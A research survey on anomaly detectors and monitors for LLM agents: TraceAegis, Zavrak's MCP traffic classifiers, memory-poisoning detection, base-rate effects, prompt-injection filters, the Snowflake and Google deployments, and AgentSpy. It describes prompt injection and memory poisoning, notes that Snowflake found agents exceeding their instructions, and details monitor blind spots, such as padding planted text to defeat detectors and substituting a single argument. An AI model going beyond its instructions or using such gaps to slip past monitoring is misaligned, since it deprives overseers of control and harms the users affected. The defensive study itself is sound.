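The benchmark also favours TraceAegis because the system's designers created the anomalies. They made the semantic ones by breaking the link between a symptom and a department, or between an item and a division, and TraceAegis writes its rules about these same links. A real attacker might leave the links intact and change something the rules don't cover.

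The abnormal traces also differ in length from the normal ones. In the clinic, benign traces average 4.67 calls, those with unfamiliar sequences average 3.41, and those with wrong content average 6.63, although Liu and colleagues describe the last group as slight perturbations of normal tasks. A model judging the traces could use length as a clue, but real attacks may not differ in length from normal traces.

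TraceAegis examines traces after the agent has finished, so it cannot block harmful calls. Dang shows that a gateway can check each call against learned sequences before it runs, adding 2.2 milliseconds per call, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also uses learned behaviour to block calls. TraceAegis would be slower if used this way, because its semantic check has to wait for a language model. False alarms would also matter more, because they would interrupt somebody's work instead of giving an analyst another alert to review. In Dang's tests, 2.0% of benign tasks failed.

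Liu and colleagues also assume that new traces can add relations between tools but never cancel old ones. This keeps the detector's profile of normal behaviour consistent as it grows, but it also means that new traces can't correct mistakes in the profile. If an attack slips into the training traces, its sequence of calls counts as normal from then on. So does behaviour that is no longer legitimate, such as copying in the bookkeeper whose contract has ended. To fix either problem, an operator would have to remove the old traces and rebuild the profile.

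The published algorithm doesn't fully satisfy the assumption either. In the inbox example, it discards an ordering it found earlier (search before read), which also makes the detector more permissive.

### Three other detectors

SentinelAgent, by He and colleagues, is designed to work without a collection of normal traces. A language model reads the configuration of a group of agents and predicts their normal and abnormal behaviour, and security experts then correct its predictions. Its designers considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as a possible attack, which is similar to TraceAegis's structural check, but they expected too many false positives and built a library of attack paths instead.

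In the SentinelAgent study of an email assistant, the attacks used the same agents and tools as legitimate replies, so they could not be detected from the path alone. In one case, a message told the assistant to forward it to an outside address. SentinelAgent had to judge the content, as TraceAegis does in its semantic check.

*TrajAD* detects mistakes rather than attacks. These mistakes include invalid arguments, pointless loops, and continuing after a task is finished or has become impossible. The detector is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on 90% of a set of 63,484 sessions, with the rest held back for testing. Half of the sessions in the set contain an artificial error. The detector reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, so it would need more than gateway logs.

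It also identifies the first wrong step so the agent can go back and try again. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous sessions, was 81.81%, but it correctly identified and described the wrong step in only 53.75% of cases. Detection also worked well on new kinds of tasks. A version trained without household tasks scored 83.09% on them, compared with 83.84% for one trained with them. TraceAegis, by contrast, needs normal traces from each new workflow.

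Trajectory Guard (Advani, 2026) is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned from 5,752 good sequences of steps, so it should have more trouble reconstructing a badly formed one. A second part of the network compares the sequence with the user's task, which could expose a plan that is well formed but wrong for the request. The detector therefore needs the task description, which MCP calls don't include.

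A check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with more than half a second for the language-model judges that Advani tested. F1 was 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets of anomalies. GPT-5 made both sets by adding bad steps to good sequences, for example a search for new apps in the middle of a phone-contract task. Performance fell as sequences grew longer, from 0.96 for two to five steps to 0.87 for eleven or more.

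Advani acknowledges that using anomalies written by a language model risks circularity, and therefore also tested the detector on two outside collections. It found 86% of the attacks in RAS-Eval and 92% of the failures in Who&When. However, neither test set included normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

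## The MCP traffic study: what a detector has to read

The detectors described so far differ in how much they read. Zavrak asked whether a detector that watches tool-call traffic at an MCP gateway can rely on metadata alone, such as which tools the agent called and how long the responses were, or also needs to read the content, such as the worker's mail.

### Turning a session into a graph

Zavrak represents each session as a graph in which every tool call is a node. A sequential link joins each call to the next, and a data-flow link joins a call to any later call that seems to reuse its result. A program adds a data-flow link when a later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of a response or any word longer than four characters from the response's first five words. If the office worker's agent reads a message that begins "Invoice 20417" and then sends an email mentioning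 that number, the program adds a data-flow link between the two calls. The program skips responses of more than 1,000 characters, so a long message would create no such link.

Each node also has numeric metadata features that describe the call: the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments, which is a number computed from their exact text. Identical arguments produce the same hash, but changing one letter produces an unrelated number. A detector can therefore use the hash to recognize repeated arguments, but not to learn what they mean.

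The content features are sentence embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each call has one embedding for its arguments and one for its response. The model processes only the first 512 characters of each text, so an instruction planted after that point in a long email wouldn't affect the response's embedding.

A graph neural network then updates each node's numbers twice, using those of the nodes it is linked to. It takes the mean and the maximum across all the nodes and turns them into a score for the session. To test whether the links help, Zavrak also trained simpler classifiers on the mean and maximum of the original embeddings. Two of these, random forest and XGBoost, combine the output of many decision trees.

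### Metadata against content

The main test used an early release of RAS-Eval, with 80 tasks in areas such as file management and web search. It has 605 harmless sessions from eight language models and 3,797 attacked sessions, all from one model, GLM-4-Flash. The attacker changed a tool's input, its output or, in 82% of cases, both.

With metadata alone, the graph network GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 0.640. With content, the same network reached 0.917. (Zavrak elsewhere attributes the 0.640 to a different graph network, GAT, but that hardly matters, because GAT scored 0.891 with content.)

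The next table compares four classifiers that read content. Recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) are for an alarm threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | RAS-Eval AUROC | RAS-Eval recall | RAS-Eval FPR | ATBench AUROC | ATBench recall | ATBench FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 0.769 | 0.107 | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 0.865 | 0.128 | 0.743 | 0.653 | 0.314 |
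| Random forest | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.191 | 0.784 | 0.613 | 0.211 |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 0.927 | 0.071 | 0.758 | 0.643 | 0.274 |

The graph added very little. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, matched GraphSAGE on RAS-Eval without using the graph's links, and the two tree-based classifiers beat GraphSAGE.

The choice of attacks probably explains the apparent conflict between this result and those for TraceAegis, which depends heavily on the order of calls. RAS-Eval's attackers mostly substitute arguments or falsify responses and leave the sequence of tools unchanged, so a metadata detector has little to find. By contrast, if a planted message made the office agent call the delete tool for the first time in a year, the tool's name alone would be suspicious. Zavrak's result shows that metadata is inadequate against attacks on content, which a monitor has to expect, but not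 that it is useless against all attacks.

A more serious problem is that the attacked sessions all come from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones come from eight. A detector that reads content could score well by recognising GLM-4-Flash's writing style instead of attacks. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify the model (the AUROC was 0.41), but that result doesn't show whether the embeddings could. A fair test would compare attacked and harmless sessions from GLM-4-Flash alone, but the dataset has too few harmless ones. Style may therefore account for an unknown share of the gap between 0.640 and 0.917.

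ATBench, with 502 harmless and 497 unsafe sessions, was much harder. The best classifier, random forest, reached 0.784. Zavrak attributes this to subtle attacks and short sessions, typically two or three calls long. The benchmark's design probably matters too. An automated pipeline generated the sessions, including the tools' responses, and people then checked the labels (Li, Luo and colleagues, *ATBench*, 2026). The pipeline wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. Some of the safe versions still contain the attack, but the agent resists it, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising hostile text.

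Even a large language model that reads the whole session, including the user's request, often gets this wrong. The best score Li and colleagues report is an F1 of 76.7%, for GPT-5.4. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40% of the safe sessions.

An operator would need labelled attacks to train any of Zavrak's classifiers, so they don't detect anomalies in the sense of Denning or Forrest and colleagues, whose methods needed only a record of normal behaviour. Zavrak also tried training a graph network on normal sessions before adding labelled examples. With labels for 10% of the RAS-Eval sessions, this network scored 0.686, while one trained only on the labelled examples scored 0.800. With all the labels, the two scored about the same. Other ways of learning normal behaviour might work better.

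### How a random split inflates the score

Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting sessions at random into training and test sets. On RAS-Eval, a random split raised the AUROC for metadata from 0.640 to 0.898, which would have made metadata look almost as good as content.

Zavrak attributes the increase to task memorisation. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets, and since different tasks use different tools, a classifier can identify a session's task from its tool names. Suppose a dataset has 90 attacked sessions of an invoice task and 10 of a calendar task, along with five harmless sessions of each. A classifier that scores every invoice session high and every calendar session low would have an AUROC of 0.70, even though it can't tell an attacked invoice session from a harmless one. The argument hash may raise the score in a similar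 way, because the same substituted file path produces the same hash in both sets.

To fix this, Zavrak split RAS-Eval by task, using 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. All the RAS-Eval results in the table come from this kind of split. With only 80 tasks, each test covers about 16, and the metadata score varied a good deal between the three runs (standard deviation 0.106). Random splitting also inflated content scores, but by less, from 0.891 to 0.992 for GAT.

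An office agent may do the same few tasks every week, which is a good reason for a detector to learn what normal invoice sessions look like, as TraceAegis would. But the classifier in the example has learned how often the dataset's designers attacked the invoice task, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to the same proportions.

Zavrak did split ATBench at random, reasoning that its sessions share no tasks. Since Li and colleagues wrote safe and unsafe versions of each scenario, some pairs may have been split between the training and test sets. Memorisation would then be more likely to hurt than help, because the label learned from one version would be wrong for the other.

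### Why one changed argument is hard to see

GraphSAGE detected 86.9% of the RAS-Eval attacks that altered both a tool's input and its output, 81.8% of those that altered only the output, and 36.8% of those that altered only the input. The last figure is 21 of 57 attacks in a single run, so it could easily be off by ten points, but the gap between it and the other two is too large to be sampling error.

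An attack on the input may replace one file path or document number with another. In the office worker's case, it would replace the accounts department's address with a stranger's. The embedding summarises the meaning of all the arguments together, and an email forwarding an invoice means much the same whoever receives it. Two legitimate emails about different invoices could easily differ more than the original and altered versions of this one. Averaging over all the calls in the session shrinks the difference further. The detector also doesn't read the worker's request, so it can't check whether the invoice was supposed to go to accounts.

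Only about 7% of the attacks in RAS-Eval are of this kind, so they have little effect on the overall recall, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could use only these attacks. Zavrak doesn't break down the results by type of attack for XGBoost, the best classifier, so it isn't clear whether XGBoost has the same weakness.

### The same operations with a different recipient

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that reads even less than Zavrak's metadata version. It uses the names, order and number of an agent's tool calls, but not their arguments or responses. In the memory poisoning attack, a document gives the agent a false rule, such as that all outgoing mail must go to an outside auditor, and the agent saves it to memory. In a later session, the agent recalls the rule and sends mail to the attacker.

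The detector had an AUROC of 0.99 at telling successful attacks from failed ones, but none of the sessions were harmless. Random splitting was a problem here too, because the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 different combinations of feature values, and all but three sessions had an exact match in the training data. Leong found that a lookup table of the 22 combinations did just as well as the detector.

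Leong then ran a preregistered test on harmless sessions, with the design fixed before data collection. Agents running on 13 models had to send their team a status email. In most cases, their memory already contained facts such as meeting times and deadlines. The detector flagged 41.2% of the 4,160 sessions. The rate was 57.6% when the instructions told the agent to consult its memory and 24.7% when they left this optional.

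The detector flagged every session in which the agent recalled a fact before sending an email, and no others. A successful attack involves the same operations in the same order and differs only in the recipient. Better training can't solve this problem, because any classifier that reads only operations must give two sessions with identical operations the same score. A model's writing style can't explain Leong's result, which makes it a useful complement to Zavrak's.

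The number of false alarms depended largely on whether the agent checked its memory before sending an email. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 didn't check and triggered no alarms, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually did and triggered alarms in 76–100% of sessions. So the detector flags agents for looking things up, which most operators would want them to do. Even at the lower false-positive rate of 24.7%, if 1% of sessions were attacks, only about one alert in 26 would be a real attack.

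A detector that also checks whether the recipient is outside the company can still raise many false alarms. This check would have worked perfectly in the first test, because all the harmless emails went to colleagues. Leong therefore ran another test in which two models had to write to outside clients, vendors and auditors. A rule that raised an alarm whenever the agent recalled something and then emailed an outsider flagged 58 of 129 legitimate messages, or 45%. Leong has withdrawn the advice, given in an earlier version of the paper, to use the detector as a first filter before a check on recipients. A better monitor would probably have to judge whether the recipient makes sense for the message or the task, but Leong didn't test one.

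Some attacks leave little trace even in the full content of tool calls. In many agents, the surrounding software retrieves memories and adds them to the prompt without a tool call. When Leong delivered the false rule this way, the detector missed all 57 successful attacks. A monitor that also read arguments could still find the stranger's address in the send call, but it couldn't trace where the address came from. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give another example in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, which describes the current version of RAS-Eval. An agent runs a script called audit.py, which secretly creates a forbidden folder, and a later step deletes the folder. The log shows that the agent ran the script but not what the script did.

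### The cost to privacy

A monitor that reads the content of the office agent's tool calls also reads messages from customers, suppliers and others who write to the firm, most of whom won't know the monitor exists. Zavrak acknowledges that a metadata detector with an AUROC of 0.64 may be the only option where privacy rules restrict reading that content.

False alarms also mean that somebody has to open harmless sessions. If XGBoost's false-positive rate on RAS-Eval held in an office, an analyst would read the mail in 71 of every 1,000 harmless sessions. If attacks were rare, most flagged sessions would be harmless. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks.

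An operator can reduce the exposure. The embedding model is small enough to run on the operator's own computers, so the mail needn't go to another company. The operator could also store the embeddings and discard the text, although Zavrak didn't test how much of a message someone could reconstruct from them. Zavrak suggests training a detector across several organisations with federated learning, in which each organisation keeps its own data, but leaves this to future work.

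Zavrak's detector also needs the complete session to build the graph, so it raises an alert only after the agent has emailed the invoice. Zavrak recommends it for audits and incident investigations. To stop the email, the detector would have to score the unfinished session before each call, with a threshold for how much evidence justifies interrupting the agent.

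## Detectors facing rare attacks: a re-evaluation and two deployments

Suppose a firm takes Zavrak's advice and audits its agents' finished sessions every night, using XGBoost, the best of the classifiers tested on RAS-Eval. In that test, XGBoost flagged 92.7% of the attacked sessions and 7.1% of the harmless ones. The share of the firm's alerts that are real attacks would depend mostly on how often anyone attacks its agents, which the test didn't measure.

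### The base-rate formula

The base rate, π, is the share of all sessions that are attacks. If a detector has recall R and false-positive rate F, the attacks it flags make up a share πR of all sessions, and the harmless sessions it flags make up a share (1 − π)F. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the precision:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack, so π = 0.001. With R = 0.927 and F = 0.071, πR is 0.000927 and (1 − π)F is about 0.0709, which gives a precision of about 1.3%. Out of 100,000 sessions, XGBoost would flag about 93 of the 100 attacks and about 7,090 harmless sessions, so the analyst would open roughly 77 false alerts for each real one.

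Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught every attack with the same false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 1.4%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one harmless session in 1,100. By a standard rule of thumb, a detector that raises no false alarms in n harmless sessions has a true false-positive rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate of 0.09% would therefore take over 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and RAS-Eval has only 605 harmless sessions.

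Abbasi and colleagues credit this argument to Axelsson, who made it in 2000 about ordinary intrusion detection. AUROC does not reflect the problem, because it does not depend on how rare attacks are.

### How common attacks were in earlier tests

Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including TraceAegis, *TrajAD*, Trajectory Guard, Skynet and Zavrak's classifiers. In the test sets that mixed normal sessions with attacks or anomalies, the share of attacks or anomalies ranged from 16.5% in one of Skynet's tests to 86.3% in Zavrak's test on RAS-Eval.

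Researchers need enough attacks to measure recall, so a high share of attacks in a test isn't a mistake in itself. But it raises precision and F1, so a good score on a balanced test may be a poor guide to performance in an office, where attacks are rare. The table applies the formula to XGBoost's recall and false-positive rate at five attack shares.

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Source of the share | Precision |
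|---|---|---|
| 86.3% | Zavrak's test on RAS-Eval | 98.8% |
| 50% | Roughly the test of TraceAegis | 92.9% |
| 16.5% | The lowest share among the evaluations | 72.1% |
| 2% | A rate that Abbasi and colleagues use | 21.0% |
| 0.1% | The example above | 1.3% |

None of the eleven evaluations varied the share of attacks. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only Dang's included attackers who adapt to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues found the evaluations through targeted searches, not a systematic review, and say they may have missed some.

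### Testing detectors at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift has 12,536 sessions, all written by a language model, covering email, banking, the web, coding and medicine. Some of its harmless sessions are "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The AgentDojo sessions are recordings of five language models, with 392 harmless sessions and 2,294 in which the attacker succeeded.

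They trained several detectors on AgentDrift. The simplest uses ten facts about a session's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the average length of the tools' responses. A combined version adds the number of calls to each tool. A small neural network uses the ten facts and the sequence of tool names. A text classifier uses everything in the session, including whatever the attacker planted. They set each detector's alarm threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data.

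Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit that needed no training on either benchmark. At each step, it prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions so far to check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The prompt leaves out the tools' responses, which is where planted text arrives. The researchers ran it with Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and kept its own alarm rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong.

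In the table, recall, the false-positive rate (FPR) and precision are for AgentDrift, and precision assumes that 2% of sessions are attacks.

| Detector | AgentDrift AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision | AgentDojo AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 0.482 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 0.473 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 0.513 |
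| Text classifier | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 0.934 |

When attacks make up 2% of sessions, the combined detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true alert. If attacks made up 0.1% of sessions, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all of a firm's harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A firm whose agents do security work, for example, should expect precision nearer the lower figure.

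The text classifier, the apparent exception, succeeded because it had learned to recognise the templates used to write the AgentDrift benchmark's sessions. The token "2026" appeared in 74.2% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and only 4.6% of the attacked ones. Removing digits made almost no difference, because many other words also distinguished the two groups.

### When the agent gets new tools

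An office agent that reads mail this month may also manage calendars next month. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from the detectors at test time. When every tool was familiar, the detectors that used names did better than the one that used behaviour alone. That advantage disappeared once about half of the calls went to unfamiliar tools. With every name hidden, the sequence network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while the behaviour-only detector stayed at 0.830.

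The sequence network uses the same code for every unknown tool. That code never appeared in training, so the network never learned how to treat it, and its presence made harmless sessions look more like attacks. The false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. An operator who gave an agent new tools could therefore see most of its harmless sessions flagged.

Abbasi and colleagues solved part of this problem simply by retraining the network with a random 20% of the tool names replaced by the unknown code. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid, and its AUROC fell only to 0.794. AgentDrift probably exaggerates the problem, since its five areas have no tools in common. A similar test on AgentDojo didn't consistently reproduce the change in the detectors' ranking.

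The behaviour-only detector has a different weakness. It relies heavily on the length of tool responses, because they tend to be short in AgentDrift's attacked sessions. But an attacker controls the length of the planted text. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in every attacked session, the combined detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence network caught none of the attacks. They didn't check whether the longer text would still fool an agent.

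### Moving to another benchmark

On AgentDojo, every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Detectors of the same kinds trained on AgentDojo reached between 0.741 and 0.996, so the sessions do contain a signal that detectors can learn. But a detector can reach the top of that range by learning very little, because five fixed phrases from the benchmark's attack templates appear in 99.6% of the compromised sessions and none of the harmless ones. A rule that looked only for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998.

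AlignmentCheck did transfer. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. The most likely explanation is that it compares each action with the user's request, which the other detectors cannot do, but Abbasi and colleagues' study design can't confirm this. They also warn that Meta evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark.

Even so, the alerts would be hard to use. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the compromised sessions and 17.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8% respectively, which raises the precision to 32.0%. But that estimate is uncertain (20% to 59%) because there were few harmless sessions, and on AgentDrift the same monitor flagged nearly a third of the harmless sessions.

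### False alarms from input filters

The same arithmetic applies to filters that read incoming text. Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (this is not the Liu who was first author on the TraceAegis paper). To get tool responses that were certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker and no language model involved. This produced 339 responses from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

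The next table gives results for five of the filters. The last column shows the share of AgentDojo injections caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms, and the other columns use each filter's default threshold.

| Filter | AgentDojo responses flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench responses flagged | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% |
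| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |

All of the flagged responses were harmless. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. A task usually involves several responses, and Liu counts the task as stopped if the filter flags any of them, so the third column is worse than the second.

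Much of the false-positive problem comes from the format of tool responses. When Liu stripped AgentDojo's responses of field names, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% on a related set of responses, and it caught about as many injections as before. A filter's false-positive rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool responses, but filters with many false positives on one agent benchmark tended to have many on the other. Detection rates were much less consistent across benchmarks. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark whose material it had partly trained on, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

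The best filters therefore raise far fewer false alarms than most of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested. Horizon-Labs had trained on text that resembled tool responses, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. But Liu tested the filters only against the fixed attacks that come with the benchmarks, and an attacker who knew which filter a firm used would probably do better.

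### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

The cloud data company Snowflake has used a detector on its own staff's agents and plans to offer it as part of a gateway product. Snowflake reports that reviewers examined 610 sessions the detector had flagged. They looked at the original requests, what the agents did, whether anyone had authorised it, and what happened as a result.

They confirmed 21 of the 610 as dangerous activity, or 3.4%. Another 2 were candidates, 26 needed more context, and 561 were authorised engineering or security work. If all 28 unresolved cases were dangerous, the share would be 8.0%.

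Most false alarms came from work whose steps resemble those of an attack, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting or reviewing security. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context. The confirmed cases included people misusing agents and agents exceeding their instructions. Other controls had blocked some of these attempts, but some had real effects.

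These figures are valuable because they come from real work rather than a benchmark, but Snowflake says they don't represent production accuracy. The review covered only sessions that the detector had flagged, so the number of missed cases is unknown and recall can't be calculated. Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the detector checked to find the 610, so the false-positive rate can't be calculated. The detector was also designed mainly to catch people misusing agents for hacking, so it may do worse on an agent hijacked by a planted email.

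In another account, Snowflake describes a two-stage version. A small model screens every session, and a larger one examines those that look dangerous, using extra information such as the user's role and permissions. In a trial on about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One case was real. An agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like network scanning.

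One case is too few to establish a base rate, but one in 12,000 is about 0.008%, much rarer than the 0.1% in the worked example. Three other models also reviewed every session, including those the detector had passed, and people looked at the sessions where the models disagreed. Snowflake doesn't say whether this review found anything the detector had missed.

The system now reads about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which is at most about 36. That is a manageable number to review, but a low flag rate doesn't show that the alerts are right or that the detector catches much. High accuracy doesn't show this either, because if one session in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast models in its plans, but doesn't say what data that figure refers to.

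### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google has a similar system for agents that its cloud customers build with its Python development kit and run on its platform, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. A fast statistical pass over the logs of all sessions flags the unusual ones. A language model then analyzes those and produces a verdict with an explanation. If a case needs a closer look, a further layer examines the individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

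Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an inventory agent. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the catalogue each time, until it has retrieved every item. Every call is allowed and none returns an error. The statistical pass flags the number of calls and the repetition. The language model infers from the whole exchange that somebody is systematically copying the catalogue. It reports resource exhaustion, with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

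This example shows what execution-level detection can add, since neither an input filter nor a rule about individual calls would have flagged it. But a stocktaker might make the same calls for a legitimate reason, and Snowflake's review suggests that such cases will be common. A thief could also copy the catalogue in small pieces over many sessions, none unusual enough for the statistical pass to detect.

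The 95% is the system's own estimate for one session. Google would have to compare many such estimates with actual outcomes to show that they are reliable. Neither the documentation nor Help Net Security's article gives a recall, precision or false-positive rate.

The system was in private preview in September 2026 and seems to have stayed there. Customers still have to request access through a form, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list no public preview or general release in entries up to 21 October. In late November, Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) listed four tools that customers can use to monitor agents. Agent Anomaly Detection wasn't among them, but this is weak evidence because the system's findings appear in one of the four, Google's Security Command Center.

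The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't stop the call that triggers a finding. A customer can have the agent's program check for findings and block later calls if the severity and probability are high enough, which might protect the second half of the catalogue in the inventory agent's case.

### Raising the share of real alerts

Google and Snowflake both review sessions in stages, the most obvious way to reduce false alarms without running a large model on every session. Suppose XGBoost passed its alerts to AlignmentCheck running on Claude, and the two made mistakes independently. By a rough calculation with AlignmentCheck's results on AgentDojo, the pair would flag 0.27% of harmless sessions, and precision at a base rate of 0.1% would rise from 1.3% to about 23%. With its results on AgentDrift, precision would rise only to about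 3.5%.

The real gain would probably be smaller in both cases, because the second detector is more likely to flag a harmless session that the first one flagged. Recall would also fall, to about 82% or 81%, because both detectors would have to catch each attack.

Giving the reviewing model more context addresses the cause of Snowflake's false alarms more directly. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from its penetration testers, the screening model flagged risky activity by every tester, but the second stage raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. The trial shows that context can remove false alarms, but not whether the system would still catch a real attack, because Snowflake reports none among those sessions. An intruder who took over a tester's agent might well benefit from the same authorisation.

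Giving detectors more context also reduces privacy. Google's system requires customers to log the full text of prompts and responses. Snowflake removes access keys and users' identities before passing a session to the models, but the models still need a rough account of what the user asked for and had permission to do. An operator who wanted to run a monitor like AlignmentCheck at an MCP gateway would also have to supply the user's request separately.

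A third approach is to fit the detector to one agent. Detection was no better than chance on a new benchmark but scored 0.741 or more on a familiar one, which suggests that this fitting is necessary, at least for detectors that learn from examples. It isn't sufficient, because TraceAegis learned each agent's own workflows and, with one of its models, still flagged roughly 8% of the clinic agent's harmless traces by the estimate given earlier.

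Adjusting only the alarm threshold is easier, but it doesn't fix a detector that ranks sessions badly. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions from a new area to set the threshold so that the detector raised about as many alerts as before. The combined detector still flagged 21.7% to 31.2% of harmless sessions on average. The sequence network, with its threshold set for a 2% attack rate, caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

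Google is working on letting customers describe the anomalies they want to detect in ordinary language and test the resulting detectors on past traffic. Such tests would be a good way to measure how often a detector interrupts legitimate work, and Liu recommends a similar approach for input filters. Past traffic is much less useful for measuring recall, because a firm's logs may contain few known attacks or none. To measure recall, somebody would have to attack the firm's agents deliberately, as the red team did in the TraceAegis study, and count the attacks the detector missed.

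## AgentSpy: monitoring at the operating-system level

Most of the detectors described so far work from an agent's tool calls, but one call can do far more than the log shows. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to build a small program written in C. The agent calls its shell tool with the command "make", and the log records one successful call. Make reads the project's list of build steps and starts a compiler for each source file. With ten source files and the GCC compiler, the build starts more than thirty processes, because GCC runs several smaller programs for each file. These processes read the source code and the library files it refers to, then write the finished program. The build steps may also download a missing library.

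All of this is harmless, and none of it appears in the log. If somebody added a build step that uploaded the programmer's private keys, the log would still contain only the entry "make".

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that records an agent's activity from outside, through the system calls that programs make to open files, start other programs and use the network. In one example, as harmless as the build, an agent checking a bibliography for invented references ran a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The system calls show 35 connections for what the agent's log records as one action.

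### Recording and comparing runs

AgentSpy runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system, so the agent can't change the host computer, though it can still reach the internet. Every run starts from the same copy of Ubuntu Linux. AgentSpy starts recording after it installs what the task needs and stops before it copies out the results, so neither step counts as the agent's behaviour. The recording covers the agent and every process it starts, directly or through a script. It leaves out very frequent system calls that don't name a file, program or host, such as reads from a file that is already open.

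To make runs comparable, AgentSpy reduces the system calls to three lists: the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote, and the hosts it contacted, each with a count. This discards the order of the calls, which Forrest and colleagues kept in their work on sendmail while ignoring file names. Bühler and colleagues chose names because files and hosts keep theirs from one run to the next, whereas process numbers change.

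AgentSpy then turns the counts into shares. If the agent made 30 of its 40 connections to Crossref, Crossref's share is 0.75. For two runs a and b, the similarity of the hosts is

similarity = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

where pₐ(r) is host r's share in run a, and the sums cover every host that appears in either run. Suppose run a made the other quarter of its connections to a second host, and run b divided its connections equally between the two. The smaller shares add up to 0.75 and the larger ones to 1.25, so the similarity is 0.6. AgentSpy does the same for commands and files and averages the three results.

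Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models from mid-2026. Each task came with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs of the same task were more similar to one another than runs in a set that included a different task. This was an easy test, because the different task was always the one with the least similar skill instructions.

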